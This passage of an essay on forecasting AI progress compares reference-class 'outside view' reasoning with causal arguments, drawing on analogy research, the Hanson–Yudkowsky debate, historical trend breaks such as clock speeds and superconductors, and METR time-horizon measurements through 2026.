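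The students still remembered the plots. In a fourth experiment, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell which one had the right structure. Gentner and colleagues also describe a well-known older study of a medical puzzle, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays that would also kill the healthy flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people usually find it. About 30% did after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort by separate roads, and about 75% did when someone hinted that the story might be relevant. Without the hint, most people who had read the story didn't think to use it.

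Surface similarity also misleads experts, but less than it misleads beginners. Mathematicians looking for a useful earlier problem often thought first of one that only looked similar, but they rejected it sooner than beginners did. In another study, students sometimes rated a superficially similar problem as more useful than one with the same solution, so people don't always recognise a sound match even when they see it.

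In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that irrelevant resemblances affect decisions too. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. He also described an imaginary international crisis to 42 political science students, whose recommendations shifted with its irrelevant similarities to historical cases. The groups were small and the cases invented, but the coaches and writers were judging something close to their daily work.

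These results give some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion to take the labels off. Calling an event a singularity or a prophecy may change what people expect of it without adding relevant information. The results weaken taw's comparison more than Hanson's. A modern believer in a transformed future looks a lot like an ancient one, so the prophets come to mind easily. Wheat, steam engines and computer programs have little visible in common, so a person has to think about growth to connect them.

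Hanson's comparison may also fail because his past cases might share only an event, a sudden, large increase in the rate of growth. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the cases also share a plot, with one thing leading to another for the same reasons. The students gave low marks for soundness to stories that shared only events. Because the stories were fiction, though, the students' marks show what people think makes a good comparison, not which comparisons give true predictions.

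Hanson could also draw on *Reviving inert knowledge*, in which Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) reported that surface similarities, such as shared characters and settings, still seem to prompt most recollections of past events. They argued that people get better at recalling past events with the same structure if they first work out the abstract pattern. If so, a forecaster who wants comparisons with real causal similarity needs abstractions to find them.

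### Several outside views

If several classes are plausible, a forecaster could use them all. Luke Muehlhauser proposed this in *Model Combination and Adjustment* with the example of a visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. She makes separate forecasts of how much she will enjoy a meal from online reviews, a friend's recommendation and her usual liking for Asian food. She weights each forecast by how well its source tends to predict her enjoyment, and picks a Thai place. Then she eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of her reference classes covers that, but she understands how the fruit works, so she uses this inside view to adjust the forecast and eats something else.

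Muehlhauser noted that Nate Silver combines forecasts to predict elections, and that Tetlock's best forecasters also drew on several models. He also suggested that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This wording invites people to ask what other reference classes there are and how much each should count, instead of treating one as privileged.

If we apply his method to AI, the argument is about how much weight to give each reference class instead of which one to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the record of prophecies gives a 1% chance of an abrupt upheaval, the growth transitions give 80%, and the great changes in design give 95%. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give a combined chance of about 44%, while weights of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 18%. The visitor to San Francisco can learn her weights from past meals, but nobody has a record of how well these three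 classes predict technological upheavals. Combining the classes still helps, because people who disagree about weights can end up with moderately different numbers instead of incompatible ones.

Readers of the post discussed a statistical reason for mixing reference classes. The standard Bayesian method of averaging several models assumes that exactly one of them is right, and as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on whichever fits best. In tests that one reader described, a method that considered mixtures of models predicted better. Mixing classes seems to suit AI better than looking for the one true class, because AI could be like farming in how its benefits spread but unlike it in how fast the inventors think.

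Another objection is that anyone who chooses several classes, weights them and adjusts the result is reasoning about the details, which is what the outside view was supposed to avoid. One commenter answered that a forecaster could commit to a method for picking her sources before she knows the question. That would remove some of her freedom to reach the answer she prefers, but few AI forecasters have done it.

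### Dropping the term

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on AI risk at Oxford, argued in 2017 that the outside view is a stopgap. Planners who compare their project with others of similar size, budget and staffing are doing roughly what a statistician does with a regression, but less carefully. Armstrong thought the comparison is useful for showing that a model leaves something out and for revealing a human bias. Once people understand the mechanism, he argued, they no longer need to dispute which reference class to use.

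He illustrated this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If a government rewards schools for better test scores, teachers find ways to raise scores without teaching pupils more. People who knew only that such schemes often fail might argue about which past schemes to count, but knowing why they fail also makes it possible to predict when they won't. A government that pays a thousand shoe factories by the number of shoes will get bad shoes. But a central bank can safely use national output to guide interest rates, because each factory contributes too little to that figure for its owner to gain by distorting it.

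Armstrong applied the same standard to Hanson's sequence of growth transitions. It has few data points, and historians already have decent explanations for each transition that are specific to its time and place. He thought this counted against any common explanation. A participant in the discussion asked whether newly discovered documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one, as they should if the two had a common cause.

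Another participant thought Armstrong had made a mistake, because one thing can have two good explanations. An object is a chair because of its shape and material, and also because Peter made it into one. Similarly, coal and wages may explain why industry started in Britain, while some general pattern explains why growth sped up so much. The reply is fair, but it shows only that a common pattern is possible. The participant also admitted that four cases don't show that a model must hold for the next. Armstrong agreed with Hanson about bias, which he thought does carry over from one era to another because people stay much the same, and he gave the example of doctors, who were educated and respected but useless for most of history.

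In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, proposed giving up the term "outside view" because people were using it for so many things. Two years earlier he had recommended that people use the outside view far more. He then noticed people using the term for extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, averaging several methods, and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He also listed things that people called the inside view, and one well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive was on both lists. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

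Kokotajlo objected to people citing the experiments on reference classes as support for everything else called the outside view, but he did not object to any of these methods. For example, someone who suspects a bias towards early dates might add ten years to an estimate by intuition and call this the outside view, though the experiments had not tested such adjustments. He wanted people to say what they were doing, whether it was extending a trend, trusting experts or guessing.

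Yudkowsky expected this to change little, because people would keep picking a class that gave the answer they wanted and call it "reference class forecasting" instead. He turned his earlier test into a rule that a forecaster is making an analogy when the new case differs from the members of a class more than those members differ from one another. A commenter doubted that the line is so clear, because even the claim that next Christmas will resemble the last ten is a judgement, though a much easier one. Another said that people usually make it clear which outside view they mean, and that the average intellectual still pays too little attention to any outside view.

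### Is AI a normal technology?

The debate continues today over AI systems that already exist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in a class with electricity and the Internet. They call these technologies normal because, although they transformed society, their effects took decades to spread. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged the whole factory around the new power source. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because people need time to change how they work, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species.

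Critics have answered much as Yudkowsky did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, disputed that the speed of earlier technologies sets a limit for AI. Electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system could do much of the work of fitting itself into a business. A company that uses AI to improve AI also doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

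Hanson's hammer is useful here because the two sides are partly asking different questions. Electricity looks like a good precedent for how soon AI will change hospitals, since hospitals still have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The executives have reported little effect from AI so far, as that precedent would lead us to expect. Electricity is a much weaker guide to how fast an AI company can improve its own models, because the company already has the staff, the computers and the motive to change its methods at once.

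The two sides still disagree about how far faster research inside AI companies would speed up everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly point out that promoters of earlier technologies also called them exceptional, but their critics can fairly reply that none of those technologies did research. The critics' reply is a claim about causes, and measurements such as METR's have begun to test it, which was not the case in 2008.

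## What happened when trends and causal arguments disagreed

When Yudkowsky asked in November 2008 how trends and causal arguments had fared against each other, a commenter on his post sided with trends. The commenter wrote that people who had planned on computers improving faster or slower than Moore's law had failed, while those who just looked at the graph had succeeded. As examples of failure, the commenter gave Star Bridge, which sold machines it called hypercomputers, and Ted Nelson, who had worked since the 1960s on Xanadu, a worldwide system of linked documents. Yudkowsky replied that he understood the reasoning but knew no systematic way to settle the disagreement.

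By 2010 he had examples of his own, including Nelson. In the comments on taw's post, he asked whether anyone using past cases had foreseen the Internet as well as Nelson had, and he asked the same about the physicist Leo Szilard and the nuclear détente. He thought such people should have been less sure of themselves but had still done better than those who said that something would never happen because it never had.

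Both sides can cite Nelson because he was right that people wanted linked documents on a worldwide network, but wrong to think his own team could deliver them in time. The planning experiments are relevant only to the delay.

Both lists came from memory, and people remember spectacular failures and successes best. A better case would include a trend forecast and a causal argument that were both recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

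### Cases with dated forecasts

| Trend | Forecast from the trend | Argument from causes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US house prices | July 2005: Ben Bernanke, then the president's chief economic adviser, calls a national fall unlikely because there has never been one | August 2002: the economist Dean Baker argues that prices have outrun rents and are in a bubble | Prices rose until 2006, then fell by about a quarter by 2012 |
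| Processor clock speeds | 2000: Intel expects 10 billion cycles per second by about 2011 | February 2001: Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warns that chips are on course to become impossibly hot | Growth stalled in 2004, below 4 billion |
| Transistor density | 1975: Gordon Moore expects a doubling about every two years | September 1999: Paul Packan of Intel writes that the problems ahead have no known solutions | Growth was still on track in 2013 |
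| Neural networks | Late 1990s: the roboticist Hans Moravec expects cheap computers to match the brain's power in the 2020s | June 2008: Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect thought from a network because it resembles a brain | By the mid-2020s large networks did much work that had required human thought |

Yudkowsky mentioned house prices only after they had fallen, as an example of how a trend can fail even without a tremendous change in its causes. Baker had reasoned that people can rent instead of buying, so prices can't outpace rents for long unless buyers expect further rises, and that expectation can't last forever. Prices did eventually fall, but only after rising for another four years. Similar reasoning has failed elsewhere, so looking only at the American crash makes it easy to overrate the argument. In 2008 the economist Steve Keen predicted that Australian house prices would fall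 by about 40%, but they soon reached a new high.

Clock speeds are a stronger case for causal reasoning. They rose from 66 million cycles per second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached nearly 4,000 billion by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 billion. Engineers had been able to lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, which let them raise the speed without concentrating more heat. That stopped working when the tiny transistors began to leak current. Gelsinger had projected that, if the trend continued, a chip would give off as much heat for its area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as much as the Sun's surface by 2015. He had measurements and well-understood physics, so his argument was much closer to a precise inside view than to Yudkowsky's weak inside view. But he also found the obstacle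 by extending a trend, in heat rather than clock speed.

Packan's warning about transistor density came from the same company and concerned similar physics. The obstacle he described was real, because the insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming only a few atoms thick. But Intel found another insulating material and began selling chips that used it in 2007, and Yudkowsky himself noted in 2013 that density had stayed on track. So the commenter was right about density, but someone who relied only on the graph of clock speeds in 2003 would have been badly wrong. The outcome depended on whether engineers could find a way around the obstacle, which was hard to know in advance.

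Hanson was less sure of his forecast than Yudkowsky was of his. Hanson put the chance that his sequence of growth modes wouldn't continue at between a quarter and a half, while Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence improved technology more slowly than human engineers had. Hanson's caution looks reasonable, given how differently the two chip trends turned out. But humans designed the chips throughout, so neither trend tests what happens when a different kind of mind takes over the work.

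### What neural networks did to Yudkowsky's rule

The neural network case is hard to judge because Yudkowsky made several claims in his June 2008 post, and some have held up much better than others. He argued that two things that share one property need not share another, that simulated neurons resemble real ones about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too.

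Some readers called this a straw man. He answered by naming a company, Artificial Development, that had raised millions of dollars for such a project, and by recalling the enthusiasm of the 1980s. He also said he respected researchers who understood the limits of gradient descent, the method engineers still use to train networks by repeatedly adjusting their connections to reduce errors. He was therefore criticizing only part of the field, although his example of a computer in the shape of a little person made his criticism sound broader.

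He also wrote that nobody should expect a network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. That standard turned out to be far too strict. Today's large networks are nowhere near that similar, yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can probably solve, without writing out any reasoning, about half of problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right on the available tests.

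Yudkowsky's demand for an explanation has fared worst. He wrote that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without comparing it to a brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. He was thinking of computer chips, whose designers can prove in advance that a circuit will add. The engineers who built large language models had no such proof. They chose a general design, trained it on enormous amounts of text and found out afterwards what it could do. They had a partial explanation, that a network trained to predict text will do better if it can identify what the text is about, but this was much less than the understanding he required.

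Still, resemblance to the brain doesn't explain why these networks succeeded, since the networks of the 1980s resembled it too. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they made the same kind of network larger and trained it on more text. The larger networks were hardly more brain-like in design than the smaller ones, so scale and training must account for most of the improvement. The design may still matter, since other methods might not have improved as much at the same scale.

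The evidence therefore refutes Yudkowsky's strict standard and the way he applied the rule, but not the rule itself. He wrote as though the weakness of one argument for neural networks were a reason to expect them to fail. He imagined a network that does nothing and asked, "Why should it?" Five months later, he described a method of making predictions only when the evidence is lopsided. By that method, he should have made no prediction about neural networks.

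Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and extended the growth of computer hardware to predict when computers would match it. Yudkowsky had once made similar forecasts but came to think them silly, because the hardware a mind needs depends on how the mind works. Moravec's forecast turned out better than this objection suggested it would. The objection is still sound, and other people who extended the same hardware trend got different dates because they chose different estimates for the brain, so one good date is not enough to show that the method is reliable.

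### Tests on larger samples

The forecasting researchers Armstrong and Collopy (1993) ran something close to the test Yudkowsky asked for 15 years later. In *Causal Forces*, they labelled economic and demographic statistics by how the known causes should push them, for example towards growth or decay. They then looked at the cases where the recent trend ran the other way. Suppose road deaths per mile usually fall as cars get safer, but have risen for the past three years. Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method, would extend the rise. Armstrong and Collopy's rule was to forecast no change when a trend runs against its causes.

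On 20 such series, the no-change forecast's typical error was 18% smaller than that of Holt's method one year ahead and 40% smaller six years ahead. Results were similar on four other sets of data, with errors 17% smaller for 943 short-range forecasts and 43% smaller for 723 long-range ones. In a later study of 671 forecasts for series like these, Armstrong and Collopy (2001) found that 81% of the errors were in the direction the causes pointed, rising to 89% for forecasts six years ahead.

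These results support Yudkowsky more clearly than any of his own examples do. The causal information gave only a direction, as the weak inside view does, yet it improved the forecasts, most of all over longer periods. But the causes in these studies were familiar and long-standing, and it was the recent trend that departed from them. Yudkowsky was concerned with a trend that matches its causes for decades, until the causes change. Six years is also a short horizon for that question.

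Knowing the causes doesn't always improve a forecast. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 complicated series, such as airline accidents and cigarette production, into parts driven by different causes. This cut forecast error by more than half in the nine series that at least partly met their conditions for using the method, and made little difference in the other three. *Rule Based Forecasting* (2020) reports that rule-based forecasting, which uses expert knowledge to adjust how trends are extended, neither helps nor harms when conditions such as good knowledge of the subject are missing.

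*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, counts how often trends break. It covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis, and measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

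Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. An average trend had about one such jump per thousand years of data, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

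New causes were behind several of the biggest jumps. The telegraph and the aeroplane each overtook ships across the Atlantic, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had never been much more than twice as powerful. But penicillin was also a new kind of medicine, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress in American syphilis deaths. Jet engines didn't put the land speed record more than ten years ahead of its long-run trend either, although the record then rose by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8. A forecaster who expects every new cause to break a trend will often be wrong, and may also expect a sudden jump when the new cause changes the rate of progress instead.

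*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes some jumps in enough detail to compare the trend with what people could have predicted from causes. In 1945 the fastest aeroplane crossing of the Atlantic averaged 288 knots, and the trend for aeroplanes pointed to gradual gains. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record was therefore bound to jump as soon as rockets had enough range, and in 1957 a Soviet missile raised it to about 10,000 knots. Grace thinks people following rocket development could have predicted this, but she made the argument with hindsight.

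Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are a case where the causal argument did worse than the trend. Physicists thought a 1957 theory, which later won a Nobel Prize, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in an unexpected kind of material, and the next year they found a superconductor that worked above 90. The trend greatly underpredicted this jump, but it didn't imply an upper limit. Yudkowsky's causal argument about AI has much less support than that theory had.

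The history of ship sizes is a warning against extrapolating trends that speed up. The largest British warships grew along a curve that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s, much like the curve Roodman fitted to world output. In the 1850s Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another four decades. Shipbuilders could have learned more by asking how many passengers and how much cargo such a ship would carry than by extending the curve.

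The survey includes two measures of AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its trend. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old. As of 2020, people who extended AI trends had a fairly good record.

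### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

A well-known recent trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending the trend by nine months gives about 2.4 hours for November 2025. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, reached 5.3 hours. METR later changed its calculation, lowering recent values by up to 20%, but the model's horizon is still well above the forecast.

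METR had also changed its test tasks, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 update, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also gives a causal argument for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, based on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If a company uses 1% of its computing power for this training, it can increase the amount fiftyfold by moving to 50%. After that, the amount can grow little faster than the company's total computing power. Extending the recent trend would predict no slowdown in those years, so this is the kind of conflict Yudkowsky asked about.

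Nobody can yet say who was right, because the models now exceed the range the test can measure reliably. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also says it may measure new models late or skip them. A real slowdown and a further speed-up could therefore both look like a model reaching the top of the scale.

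A second trend forecast failed within months. The researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra had earlier measured how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would be 30 minutes at the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated Astra's horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour.

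The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These experts could use any method, including causal reasoning, so their errors are some evidence against both trend extrapolation and causal arguments.

These three results are less independent than they look. They cover roughly the same 18 months and many of the same companies' models, so a single burst of progress would have made all three forecasts too low. People are also more likely to write about a trend when it breaks. Yudkowsky would have expected faster progress once AI did the research, but humans still directed the research throughout this period. The errors show that AI progress can accelerate quickly, but they don't test his reason for expecting it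 to.
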